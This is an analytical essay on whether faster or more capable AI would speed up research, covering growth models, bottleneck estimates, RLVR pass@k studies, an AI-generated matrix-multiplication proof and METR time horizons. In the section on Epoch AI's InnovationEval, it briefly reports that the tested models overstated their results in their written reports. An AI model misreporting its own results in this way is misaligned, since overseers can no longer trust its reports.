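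Ideas seem to get harder to find. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Nicholas Bloom and colleagues (2020), which found that steady growth required more and more research effort in all the industries it studied, from agriculture to semiconductors.

The equation has no separate term for speed. If everything in research ran twice as fast, including the experiments, each year would contain two years' worth of research and Ȧ would double. Doubling the number of researchers would increase Ȧ less, by a factor of 2^λ, or 1.41 if λ is 0.5. With the illustrative shares above, if only the thinking ran twice as fast, a year would contain 1.18 years' worth of research.

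Yudkowsky (2013) argues in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* that extra people are a poor substitute for time because some discoveries have to come after others. Nobody could have invented the jet plane at the same time as the internal combustion engine, for example. He notes that the chipmaker Intel had not doubled its research staff to produce new generations of chips twice as fast, and infers that Intel expected its best future discoveries to build on its current ones. Carl Shulman suggested to him that Intel might also have been waiting for discoveries made elsewhere. Computers can carry out very long sequences of steps quickly. Yudkowsky estimates that a 2013 processor could perform about 10^14 steps in a day, one after another. People talking without a break for 150,000 years, with one remark every five seconds, would have made only about 10^12 remarks, though a remark contains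 much more than a processor step.

Because ideas get harder to find, a single increase in research speed raises the growth rate of technology only temporarily. Suppose that the number of researchers grows by 4% a year and that λ is 1. If the whole research process permanently becomes twice as fast, technology eventually gets about 17 years ahead of where it would have been, then grows at its old rate. The lead is about four years if research becomes 1.18 times as fast, and about 40 years if it becomes five times as fast.

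Quality is harder to represent. Economists usually count a researcher with twice the productivity as two researchers, which makes quality equivalent to numbers. Tadepalli points out that this implies some number of first-year computer-science students would together do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli finds this implausible, as would anyone who thinks of intelligence as capacity.

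If better researchers learn more from each trial, a larger δ represents them more naturally than a larger R, because duplicated work reduces the effect of raising R but not of raising δ. With λ at 0.5, doubling everyone's productivity multiplies progress by 1.41 if it is modeled as doubling R, but by 2 if it is modeled as doubling δ. Neither choice represents someone who can do a kind of work that nobody else can.

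### Whether thought can replace experiments

The ten-round project allows no exchange between thinking and testing. In practice, people can sometimes think harder in order to run fewer experiments, or run many experiments to avoid thinking. Economists describe how easy this is with the elasticity of substitution, σ. If σ is 0, research needs thought and experiments in fixed proportions, as a recipe needs flour and eggs. If σ is above 1, enough of either can make up for a shortage of the other. A common formula for the resulting research effort is

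(0.7 · E^ρ + 0.3 · T^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ.

E is the amount of experiment and T is the amount of thought, and both start at 1. The weights 0.7 and 0.3 are the same illustrative shares as before. When σ is 0.5, the formula gives the same results as the calculation for the ten-round project. Here is how much research effort rises for different values of σ if E stays at 1.

| σ | Twice as much thought | A thousand times as much thought |
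|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 times | 1.00 times |
| 0.5 | 1.18 times | 1.43 times |
| 1 | 1.23 times | 7.9 times |
| 2.58 | 1.27 times | 148 times |

The value of σ makes little difference when the amount of thought doubles but an enormous difference when it increases a thousandfold, so experience with small improvements in speed is a poor guide to what very large ones would do.

The value of 2.58 comes from *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025), which estimated σ for AI research, where most experiments consist of training and testing models on expensive chips. Whitfill and Wu collected 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Over those years, computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages, and the companies used far more of it per employee, as one would expect if computing power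 and researchers can easily replace each other.

However, the companies' models were also growing, so a useful experiment may have needed more and more computing power. Whitfill and Wu therefore estimated σ again, using the number of experiments a company could run at the scale of its largest models, and got −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from 0. If σ were 0, no amount of extra thought would make up for a lack of large experiments.

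We can't tell from the data which estimate is right. Whitfill and Wu had a figure for the ratio of research computing to training computing only for OpenAI in 2024, and they applied it to every company in every year. This assumes that the number of large experiments a company could run never changed, and they admit that the second estimate could be badly wrong as a result. The first estimate is also less reliable than it looks. They write that their checks gave qualitatively similar results, but when they calculated the price of computing differently, σ fell from 2.58 to 0.89. A value below 1 would make thought and computing complements instead of substitutes.

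Capacity could matter even if the second estimate is right. That model multiplies the number of large experiments a company can run by a factor x, which represents how well researchers can predict large results from small ones. If an experiment at a thousandth of full scale is as informative as a full-scale one, x is 1,000. Whitfill and Wu hold x fixed because they assume AI researchers would be no better than people at making these predictions. A mind that predicted better would get more useful experiments from the same chips. Speed alone would not have this effect, because a faster mind would still have to wait for the chips to finish.

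### Three imaginary companies

In *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, Greenblatt and Lifland try to estimate the effect of automated researchers without choosing a value for σ. They ask readers to compare three companies that do AI research with the same total amount of computing. An H100 is a chip AI companies use to train and run their models.

| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
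|---|---|---|---|
| Time to work | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Their quality | All at the median of a leading AI company | Like a leading AI company that has hired rapidly | All at the level of the world's 100 best |
| H100 chips | 500 million | 10 million | 200,000 |
| Total computing, in H100-years | 10 million | 10 million | 10 million |

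NormalCorp resembles a future AI company with human staff. AutomatedCorp's 50 years represent one year in which AI researchers work 50 times as fast as people. Greenblatt guesses that NormalCorp would need at most a tenth of its year to match what SlowCorp achieves in its week. The step from NormalCorp to AutomatedCorp is at least as large as the step from SlowCorp to NormalCorp, so he argues that AutomatedCorp should make progress at least ten times as fast as NormalCorp, and his best guess is 20 times. Anyone who thinks SlowCorp would be badly handicapped but AutomatedCorp would gain little has to explain why the two steps differ.

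If companies already balance researchers against chips, taking researchers away could hurt far more than adding them would help. Similarly, someone growing wheat with a hundredth of the usual water will harvest much less, but a hundred times the usual water will hardly help. Greenblatt doubts that this matters much, because the computing power available for AI research grew more than ten-million-fold in about 12 years without becoming useless. A commenter on Greenblatt and Lifland's post objected that the number of experiments near the largest scale had not grown in that time. If those experiments limit progress, the growth in computing power doesn't show that research can cope with a big change in the balance between researchers and chips. The same issue separates Whitfill and Wu's two estimates.

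Another commenter pointed out that SlowCorp has 625,000 chips for each researcher, and that no one today would know what to do with so many. SlowCorp also couldn't complete an ordinary training run, which takes longer than a week. Today's methods suit today's mix of staff and chips, so SlowCorp suffers from a sudden change that AutomatedCorp would have 50 years to adapt to. A fairer comparison would use a company from a world that had always had few researchers and plentiful chips, but the commenter couldn't imagine such a world well enough to have any intuition about it.

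Greenblatt concedes that a week is an awkward length of time for human work, and that losing the best researchers may hurt more than gaining many more of them would help. In his best defence of symmetry, he imagines aliens who think 50 times more slowly than people and have only mediocre researchers. They could make the same comparison and might conclude that anyone as fast as us would gain little. They would be wrong if SlowCorp is badly handicapped, and we could be making the same mistake. This is a good reason to distrust confident claims that research has just reached the point where faster thought stops helping. But such a point could still exist, and a 50-fold increase in speed could pass it.

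The comparison also cannot isolate the effect of speed, because it changes speed, headcount and quality together. Greenblatt allows for duplicated work by counting 50 times as many staff as 50^0.3, or about 3.2, times as much labour. Multiplying by 50 for speed gives about 160 times as much effective labour, before any improvement in quality. His guess of 20 times the progress therefore assumes that the fixed supply of computing holds the company back a great deal.

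Separating the effects would require at least two more companies, one that gives NormalCorp's own staff 50 years and another that gives 4,000 of the best researchers a single year. The figure of 50 also includes a factor of three for working around the clock and some allowance for better coordination, so it does not measure speed of thought alone. One commenter preferred to think of an automated workforce as people with more time to think between experiments, and suspected that thinking longer about an experiment's design has sharply diminishing returns.

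### Doing more tasks or doing them faster

Tadepalli tries to separate two kinds of improvement by dividing AI research into tasks, some of which only people can do. "Capability" is the share of tasks that AI can do, and "efficiency" is how much work it does on those tasks per unit of computing power. This resembles the distinction between capacity and speed but isn't the same, because Tadepalli also counts doing a task better with the same computing power as greater efficiency.

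Efficiency alone soon runs into a limit. If AI can do a share α of the tasks, then however efficient it becomes, total research cannot exceed the amount people could do alone multiplied by

(1 − α)^(−1/(1−σ)),

where σ now measures how easily one task can replace another. With Tadepalli's central value of 0.61, unlimited efficiency on half the tasks makes research at most 5.9 times as productive. Unlimited efficiency on 90% of the tasks raises the limit to about 370 times. Capability alone doesn't keep progress accelerating either, because a fixed supply of chips has to cover more and more tasks. An AI that could do everything but needed a warehouse of computers to replace one researcher would not add much.

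Tadepalli uses past trends to estimate whether AI progress could keep accelerating with no additional chips or people. For that to happen, the returns to efficiency and capability research must each exceed 1, meaning that each doubling of cumulative research produces more than enough improvement to drive the next doubling. The estimated return is 1.07 for efficiency, with a 95% range from 0.45 to 2.52, and 3.45 for capability, with a range from 0.60 to 8.22. Both exceeded 1 in 49% of simulations, though Tadepalli warns against reading this as a probability. Efficiency had the lower return in 80% of simulations.

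The model includes the computing power that runs AI researchers but not the computing power their experiments need, so it omits the bottleneck that the objector had in mind. Its result is therefore weaker evidence than it might seem that speed is the scarcer quality. Tadepalli also measures an AI's capability by how long a skilled person would take to do the tasks it can complete. This assumes that longer tasks are harder, but a task may take a long time simply because it is tedious.

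Economic history offers some evidence on the same question. In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) estimated what would have happened if machines had kept improving since 1950 but had never taken over any new tasks. Productivity growth in American private business between 1950 and 2023 would have been 87% lower. Most of the benefit came from using machines for more tasks, not from improving them at the tasks they already did. These machines include every kind of equipment, and few resemble minds, but the result is what one would expect if the slowest tasks hold back the rest.

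*A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) calls such tasks weak links. Computers can invert matrices (a routine operation on tables of numbers) extremely fast, but people still have to decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test. Jones adds that a desktop computer now has 100 million times as many transistors as people had access to in the 1970s, but its user is not 100 million times as productive. According to Markus' Academy, a series of online economics talks, Jones and Tonetti's model allows for explosive growth from AI, but weak links delay it by 75 years. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) attributes much of the disagreement to the importance economists give such bottlenecks.

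### Kelly's criticism of "thinkism"

Kevin Kelly, founding executive editor of *Wired*, had made a similar argument without a model in *Thinkism* (2008). He imagines that people recognise a smarter-than-human AI on 12 February 2045, and predicts that not much will happen the next day. He was responding to a scenario like Yudkowsky's, in which an AI orders proteins by email and has working nanotechnology within days. Kelly thinks this confuses intelligence with work, and he calls the idea that problems can be solved just by thinking about them cleverly enough "thinkism".

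Kelly argues that nobody has enough data to cure cancer or extend life, and that experiments on living things take days, months or years because a cell's metabolism runs at its own pace. A computer could simulate a cell much faster, but someone would still have to check the simulation against real cells. He also claims that physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider.

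The claim about colliders goes too far, since Einstein worked out general relativity mostly from facts that other physicists already knew. The argument about cells is stronger, but it concerns how soon each result arrives, not how many results one needs. Kelly denies only that the results would be instant. He expects AI to speed up discovery, perhaps significantly, and to ask questions that no human would ask.

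*Think Twice* (2013), a long reply to Kelly, lists four ways to get through experiments sooner. Researchers could make each experiment faster, use less material, run many experiments at once, or choose more useful ones. As an example of the third, it describes a machine that tests 1,536 chemical compounds at a time, using 23 billionths of a litre of each. This may not be enough when there are many candidates. If one compound in 100 million works, the machine needs about 33,000 batches on average to find it. If each test could rule out half of the remaining candidates, 27 tests would be enough.

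Ordinary people already use the first three methods, but these methods would also make a faster mind more valuable. If building and testing in the ten-round project took a tenth as long, thinking would take 81% of the total time. Doubling the speed of thought would then make the project 1.68 times as fast, instead of 1.18.

Choosing better experiments depends on capacity. *Think Twice* suggests that a higher intelligence might learn from ten experiments what a lesser one would need a thousand to learn. It gives no direct evidence for those numbers, but it describes cases in which people apparently had everything they needed except the idea. The ancient Egyptians, Greeks and Romans had the materials for a hot-air balloon, but the first recorded balloon did not fly until 1783. Greek craftsmen built the Antikythera mechanism, an astronomical calculator with about 30 bronze gears, around 100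 BC, and no one made anything comparably complex for more than 1,400 years.

If these examples are right, experiments were not always the bottleneck. The examples also don't support defining intelligence as speed, because centuries of ordinary thinking did not produce the balloon. But someone who already knows about balloons can easily overestimate how obvious they were, and *Think Twice* acknowledges that ancient Greece may have been too small a society to keep making complex gears.

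The reply then argues from speed instead, calling it absurd that minds ten million times faster than ours would make a negligible difference to science. That would be surprising, but Kelly did not say it, and the difference could be substantial yet far less than ten-million-fold. If the number of rounds stays the same, the ten-round project still speeds up by a factor of only 1.43. A reader commenting on *Think Twice* similarly argued that the slowest parts of a civilisation hold back the rest, giving the example of particle accelerators, which have nothing like Moore's law.

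### Returns to intelligence

If intelligence can help produce more intelligence, even a small return might grow into a large one. Yudkowsky compares this to the first artificial nuclear chain reaction, in Chicago in 1942. Whether such a reaction grows depends on k, the average number of further neutrons that each neutron leads to. If k is below 1, the reaction dies out. In Chicago k was 1.0006, and the number of neutrons doubled every two minutes. Growth was that slow only because a small share of the neutrons came from delayed decays. With the same k and no delay, the number would have doubled every tenth of a second. Like the wait for an experiment, the delay slows growth without stopping it.

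Yudkowsky describes three positions on the equivalent number for intelligence. People who put it below 1 argue that most problems require exponentially more computing for each equal step in performance, as 3-SAT does when a program tries every assignment, so a machine that invests its gains in improving itself would soon stop gaining much. A number slightly above 1 would produce roughly exponential growth, like the world economy's over recent decades. Yudkowsky argues for a number well above 1, partly because human brains evolved without each advance taking longer than the last. Our ancestors' brains grew only about fourfold in five million years, yet the results include science and agriculture.

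Culture complicates that argument. Yudkowsky acknowledges that people outnumber chimpanzees and share knowledge far better, so part of the gap between the species comes from numbers and communication. The more writing explains why people have nuclear weapons, the less larger brains explain it. If people also crossed a threshold that made abstract thought possible, most of these gains may have been one-time gains that a machine could not repeat.

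Yudkowsky replies that people may have crossed some thresholds but are very unlikely to have crossed every important one. For example, people cannot copy their skills directly into one another or rewrite their own minds. This is a reasonable answer to anyone who claims that human intelligence is near the limit, but it includes no estimate of how much technology would come from crossing more thresholds. Yudkowsky also concedes that growth records alone can hardly confirm or refute claims about such one-time gains.

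Cunningham and colleagues have tried to put a number on the return for AI research. They measure AI capabilities with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale based on benchmark results, and ask how much each additional point must raise research productivity for progress to keep accelerating without more people or chips. They multiply three quantities:

(return to research) × (extra research per unit of capability) × (extra capability per unit of efficiency).

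The product must exceed 1. They put the first quantity at about 1 and the third at about 6.5, so each additional point on the index has to raise research productivity by at least 1/6.5, or about 15%. They roughly estimated the actual increase at 9%, based on engineers' reports of how much AI had helped them, but they think those reports were probably too high. They expect the figure to rise as models improve.

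The estimate also covers a field where researchers can run most experiments on computers. In biology, as Kelly pointed out, researchers have to wait for processes in cells to finish.

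## What AI systems have shown about speed, ability and testing

Researchers can run experiments on AI systems that psychologists cannot run on people. They can copy a system, train one copy further, and give both versions the same problems hundreds of times. They can see whether the training made the system better at finding answers it could already find, or let it find answers it couldn't find before.

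### Fewer attempts or more problems

Developers first train a language model to predict the next word in an enormous amount of text, which produces a base model. Many then improve its reasoning through reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The model attempts a problem several times, a program checks each final answer, and training makes successful attempts more likely and unsuccessful ones less likely. Models trained this way do far better at mathematics and programming, and many people assumed they had learned new ways of reasoning.

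Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. They gave base models and their trained versions the same problems and compared their pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is right.

Suppose a test has two problems. Before training, a model gets the first right in 10% of its attempts and the second in 2%. After training, it gets the first right in 80% of its attempts and never solves the second. With one attempt at each problem, training raises its average score from 6% to 40%. With 256 attempts at each, the untrained model will almost certainly solve both problems, while the trained model will solve only one.

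To get a steadier estimate of pass@k, researchers have the model make n attempts at each problem, where n is at least k, and count the number c that are right. The estimate for that problem is 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. If one of four attempts is right, the pass@2 estimate is 1 − 3/6, or 0.5, because three of the six possible pairs leave out the right attempt.

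Yue and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, on 2,000 hard mathematics problems and tested it on 821 others. They found a milder version of the pattern from the two-problem example.

| Training steps | Practice problems, 1 attempt | Practice problems, 256 attempts | New problems, 1 attempt | New problems, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
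| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Training nearly tripled the model's score on new problems when it had one attempt at each, but lowered the score by about five points when it had 256. Another trained version of the same model solved 19 of 30 problems from a 2024 American mathematics competition, while the base model solved those 19 and four more. In a set of about 50 programming problems, a trained model solved 20, and its starting model had solved all but one of those 20. Yue and colleagues concluded that this kind of training helps a model find right answers in fewer attempts but does not give it new ways of reasoning. Distillation, in which a model learns from solutions that a stronger model has written, did widen the range of problems a model could solve.

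Lucky guesses are a problem for this comparison. The answers in that competition are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would have a 64% chance of including the right one. The researchers therefore used a version of the test without easily guessed problems and read the base model's solutions to the hardest problems it solved. In five of the six clear cases, at least one solution was sound. In one published example, the base model calculated that a negative number of residents owned four items, started over, and reached the right answer after another false start. The programming results are also hard to attribute to luck, because a program has to pass a series of tests.

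Training may not always narrow a model's range. On an easier set of problems, the score with 256 attempts rose from 96.2% to 97.2% after 150 training steps, and on the new hard problems, three of the six training methods finished slightly above the base model. These differences are small and may be due to chance.

Whether needing fewer attempts is an increase in speed or in capacity depends on how much time and work each attempt takes. If a program can check answers quickly, someone can run the base model 256 times and keep whatever is right, so the training saves only computing time. If each attempt is a prototype engine, a model that succeeds on the first attempt instead of the 256th saves 255 rounds of building and testing. That is an increase in capacity, even if the model doesn't reason in any new way.

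### Problems the base model never solved

Several papers in 2026 replied to Yue and colleagues or tried to explain their results. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that a model can reach new solutions by getting better at steps it can already do. If a solution takes 40 steps and a model gets each step right 70% of the time, it will get all 40 right about once in 1.6 million attempts. If training raises its success rate on each step to 95%, it will succeed about once in eight attempts. Without learning any new kind of step, the model can now fairly easily solve a problem that it would almost never have solved before.

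*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) took problems that a base model had failed to solve in 256 attempts and retested the model on them at each stage of training. The model became able to solve some of them, including some from a test unrelated to the training problems, but it also lost the ability to solve a growing number of problems that it could solve before. A model's total score can therefore stay level or fall even while it gains new abilities. When training used only the hardest group of problems, the model's score with 256 attempts rose above the base model's on difficult tests.

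Some of the apparent gains may be luck. If a base model solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts on average, it has a 77% chance of failing 256 times in a row, and a 23% chance of succeeding at least once in another 256 attempts without any training. But luck on a second test cannot easily explain why the model trained only on the hardest problems did better than its base model.

*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) explains the losses. If only 1% of a model's attempts use the approach that works, a batch of eight attempts will include it less than 8% of the time. Training may therefore commit the model to a wrong approach before a right one has turned up. The paper proposes a method to prevent such losses, but according to the paper, the method does not discover solutions the base model lacks.

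The dispute was still open in late 2026. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) found that training changed which answers a model gave but not how it internally represented errors in arithmetic reasoning. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues instead that a planned sequence of training problems can extend a model's abilities beyond their original range. The review *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) concludes that the effect depends on how hard the problems are for the base model. Training makes a model more reliable at what it can already do and may produce new behaviour at the edge of its ability.

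That reading seems the most reasonable, but most of the detailed evidence comes from small models and short training runs. Yue and colleagues left open whether much more training would take a model beyond the abilities it started with. Companies train their best models for far longer, and some of those models have solved problems that no person had solved.

### The exponent of matrix multiplication

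Computers constantly multiply matrices, which are tables of numbers. The textbook method for two tables with n rows and n columns takes about n³ multiplications. In 1969 Volker Strassen showed how to multiply two-by-two tables with seven multiplications instead of eight. Applying his method to blocks within larger tables reduces the work to about n^2.81. The smallest exponent that any method can approach is called ω. It can't be less than 2, because the answer contains n² numbers. Decades of work had lowered the best known exponent to about 2.371, and many researchers expected ω to be 2.

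On 24 November 2026, OpenAI released an AI-generated proof that ω, the exponent of matrix multiplication, is exactly 9/4. Doubling the dimensions of very large matrices therefore multiplies the work of multiplying them by about 4.76 under the best possible methods, compared with 8 under the textbook method.

The proof has two halves. The first, which OpenAI had published in October, shows that methods exist with exponents arbitrarily close to 9/4. The second shows that no method can have a lower exponent than 9/4. Maier (2026) outlines the second half in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*. If a method had a lower exponent, using it repeatedly could compress a certain kind of network that checks whether all the words in a list are different. But a separate argument shows that these networks cannot get smaller than a certain limit, so no such method can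 exist.

Trying one method after another could in principle have led to the first half but never to the second, because that would require ruling out infinitely many methods. Aaronson (2026) wrote in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* that he had never expected proving that ω is greater than 2 to be much easier than proving that P and NP are different. The best earlier results had shown only that the number of multiplications must be at least a fixed multiple of n², such as 2.5n², which leaves open whether ω is 2.

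The first half shows more clearly what people had been missing. Pass (2026), in *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings*, found a simpler proof of it by generalising one of OpenAI's constructions. Suppose someone wants to multiply a polynomial A by each of c + 1 others, P₁, P₂ and so on. The obvious way takes c + 1 multiplications. Pass instead multiplies A by the c differences P₁ − zP₂, P₂ − zP₃ and so on, where z is the polynomials' variable. If the results are shifted by the right powers of z and added, everything in the middle cancels, leaving only

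AP₁ − z^c · AP_(c+1).

When c is large enough, the factor z^c shifts the second of these two terms far enough to leave a gap of zeros between them. AP₁ can be read off directly, and the differences then give the other products one by one. Part of another product fits into the gap. So c multiplications yield c + 1 complete products and part of one more.

Each difference is slightly longer than the polynomials it replaces, which uses up some of the saving. By repeating the trick in many variables and converting the result to matrices, Pass gets any exponent above

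(3/2) · log(1 + 3/(c − 1)) / log(1 + 2/c).

With c = 10 this is about 2.367, already slightly better than the record before OpenAI's work. With c = 100 it is about 2.261, and it approaches 9/4 as c grows.

The central trick takes a few lines of algebra and requires no new data or powerful computer. Specialists had worked on the problem for more than fifty years without finding it, which suggests that they lacked an idea rather than time for a long calculation. The result therefore looks like evidence of capacity. But Pass was looking for a simpler route to an answer he knew existed, and the trick may look much more obvious now than it did before.

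Speed may have contributed too. A company can run many copies of a model day and night, so its models might spend more hours on a problem than all the specialists who have worked on it combined. Separating the effects of speed and ability would require knowing how many approaches the models tried and abandoned. If they tried millions, they may have been no better than people at choosing what to try.

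The models also began with what mathematicians had already written. OpenAI's October proof uses a theory that Strassen developed in the 1980s. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, Yuen describes an AI proof in another field that starts where his own paper left off and gets past the limits of his method. He thinks that specialists in two neighbouring fields, between them, probably already knew the techniques it uses to do this. A model that has absorbed several fields can connect their techniques without being a better reasoner than any of the specialists, much as the engineer transported to ancient Greece would have an advantage over the Greeks. But Yuen found one intuitive leap in OpenAI's account of the reasoning hard to follow, so wide reading may not fully explain the result.

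Mathematicians can check a proof without a laboratory. OpenAI translated its result about the exponent into Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Outsiders had rebuilt the formal proof and run it through two separate checkers by 5 December, eleven days after its release, according to Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of OpenAI's ω = 9/4 & element distinctness circuit bridge* (2026). People will take longer to understand the proof. Aaronson thinks that understanding the recent AI proofs in general may take years.

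The discovery is also not yet a technology. Pass calls his method "galactic", meaning it beats ordinary methods only on tables far too large for anyone to use. To make computers faster, someone would still have to find a practical version and test it on real machines.

### Waiting for patients

Medicine needs much more testing. Insilico Medicine, a company that uses AI to find drugs, announced in *Insilico Medicine Doses First Patient in GENESIS-IPF-3* (2026) that it had begun a Phase 3 trial of rentosertib, a treatment for lung scarring. Phase 3 is normally the last stage of testing before a company applies for approval. The company calls this the first Phase 3 trial of a drug developed with generative AI. The first patient received a dose on 9 September 2026, and the lead investigator expects approval to take three to four years if all goes well.

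Faster thought would hardly shorten that wait, because researchers have to see how patients' lungs change over months. Greater capacity could instead reduce the number of drugs that have to be tested. If one in ten drugs that enter trials works, a company that tries them one after another will need ten on average to find one that works. A designer who raised the success rate to one in two would reduce that to two, but the successful drug would still need its own trial. Rentosertib alone cannot show whether AI has improved the success rate, since any single drug might succeed or fail by chance.

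Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, argues that most fields are more like medicine than mathematics. He thinks AI systems become good at what they can practise, and in most fields they can practise only by acting in the world and waiting for the results. They can practise programming because the internet contains vast amounts of actual code, but for most other work it contains only descriptions and advice. In Reed's example, a model can learn to write convincing strategy advice for the board game Dominion from what people have written about it, but this doesn't train it to win.

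Reed also rejects two ways around the problem. He argues that learning more from each piece of data will not help if no relevant data exists, nor will simulation if the result depends on preferences that people may reveal only when offered the real thing. He points out that automatic graders accept many programming solutions that the software's maintainers would reject.

This is persuasive about elections and markets, where people react to what a newcomer does, but less so about chemistry or engineering, because molecules and metals behave the same way whoever studies them. Records made for other purposes can therefore contain useful evidence about physical systems, as old measurements of Mercury's orbit did for Einstein. Some evidence will still be missing. For example, no record can fully reveal the long-term effects of a drug that nobody has taken.

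### A growing pile of hypotheses

Scientists who use AI report a similar imbalance between thinking and testing. Codreanu and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science*, surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and the United Kingdom for Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech. Nearly half used AI daily, and on average they thought it saved them almost seven hours a week. About 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25% said it had shrunk. Codreanu and colleagues conclude that as AI makes some stages of research easier, the bottleneck moves to later stages such as testing and checking.

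A scientist who saves seven hours in a 45-hour week does the same work about 1.18 times as fast. That is a useful gain, but the survey measured scientists' own estimates of the time they saved, which may be wrong. It is also unclear how their backlogs would have changed without AI, since a scientist's list of ideas often grows over a career.

A longer list of hypotheses may not speed up discovery. If AI suggests a hundred hypotheses but doesn't help scientists choose between them, they have more to test and no better idea of where to start. Better judgement could show them which three are worth testing. The growing backlogs suggest that, for many of these scientists, AI has so far helped more with producing hypotheses than with ruling them out.

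### Inventing a training method

Invention is easier to test in AI research, because models can run many of the experiments themselves. The research group Epoch AI built a test called InnovationEval, and *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes its first results. Models had to invent a training method that would match the gains from a human-invented one in a recent paper they had never seen. That method, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, has a model teach itself from its earlier mistakes.

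The models ran experiments that used thousands of dollars' worth of computing. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did best, achieving 15% of the human method's gain, while Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. The models overstated these results in their written reports. Two newer models did better but didn't fully match the human method. They already knew about that method, so their results are weak evidence about the ability to invent.

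The models in this test could think quickly and run experiments, so neither a lack of speed nor a lack of testing obviously explains their failure. They may have been poor at choosing what to try. But the comparison is harder on them than it seems, because Epoch AI picked a human method that it knew had worked, and most human researchers did not invent that method either. Comparing models with people would require giving several human teams the same goal, budget and starting knowledge and seeing how many came close. The test also covered only one method, and other inventions might suit the models better.

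AI can speed up research without inventing much by itself. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, estimated how much faster Anthropic was making progress. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports the estimate as about twice the historical rate, though METR would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration, which Lifland and colleagues convert into a 1.7-fold speed-up from AI. Outsiders cannot easily check these estimates because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

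The bottleneck formula implies that a 1.7-fold speed-up requires AI to help with work that used to take at least 41% of the total time. That is plausible, since writing and running code takes up much of AI research. The *Technical primer* from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) reports that AI systems now propose and test their own ideas in some projects, while people still set priorities and judge which results to pursue. This division of work fits both the speed-up at Anthropic and the poor results in Epoch AI's test.

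### Counting human hours

METR is better known for measuring a model's time horizon. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, defined this as the time people typically take to complete tasks on which the model has a 50% success rate. They timed people with relevant expertise on a range of tasks, mostly in software, and gave the same tasks to AI models. If a model succeeds at nearly all the ten-minute tasks, half the two-hour tasks and hardly any of the twenty-hour tasks, its horizon is two hours. People often mistake the horizon for a measure of the model's speed, but the two hours is how long the tasks take people.

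The best models had a horizon of about an hour in March 2025. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) estimated that the best public models had horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. They also estimated that horizons on METR's tasks, which mostly involve software, were doubling about every 3.6 months.

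These are hours of human work, so a model with a 27-hour horizon might finish a 27-hour task in twenty minutes or in a week. Running it on chips ten times as fast would not change its horizon unless it had been running out of time. The measure is closer to capacity than to speed because it shows which tasks a model can complete. But like Tadepalli's measure of capability, it counts a week of copying out addresses the same as a week of designing an engine.

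METR's measure also cannot be applied to a task that no person has finished. METR can time a programmer fixing a fault, but no mathematician has proved that ω is 9/4, so there is no time to record. The measure therefore works worst for the discoveries that matter most to the argument about technology.

Success half the time may not be enough for practical work, either. A company can use a model that fails half its tasks if checking its work is inexpensive, but not if each failure wrecks a machine. Most of the tasks also have answers that a program or an expert can check quickly. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR also asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and that its staff found none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Epoch AI found faster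 progress in programming and mathematics, where companies can easily train models on checkable answers, but cautioned that progress on other kinds of work may not have sped up in the same way.

People often read more into the graph than this. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* notes that those who share it often imply that AI may soon replace a large proportion of knowledge workers. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, objects more generally that no measure of AI ability has equal units the way a thermometer does. Going from one hour to two and from 13.5 hours to 27 are both doublings, but the model may not have improved by the same amount each time.

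### Predicting the next word

In late November 2026, OpenAI leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman suggested that AI companies agree on evolving limits to how far their systems may exceed human ability, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). A company would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested using perplexity as the measure.

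Perplexity measures how well a model predicts a piece of text. The model reads the text one word, or part of a word, at a time, and gives a probability for each possible next one. If the text has T words and the model gave the actual words probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, its perplexity is

exp(−(1/T) · Σ log pᵢ).

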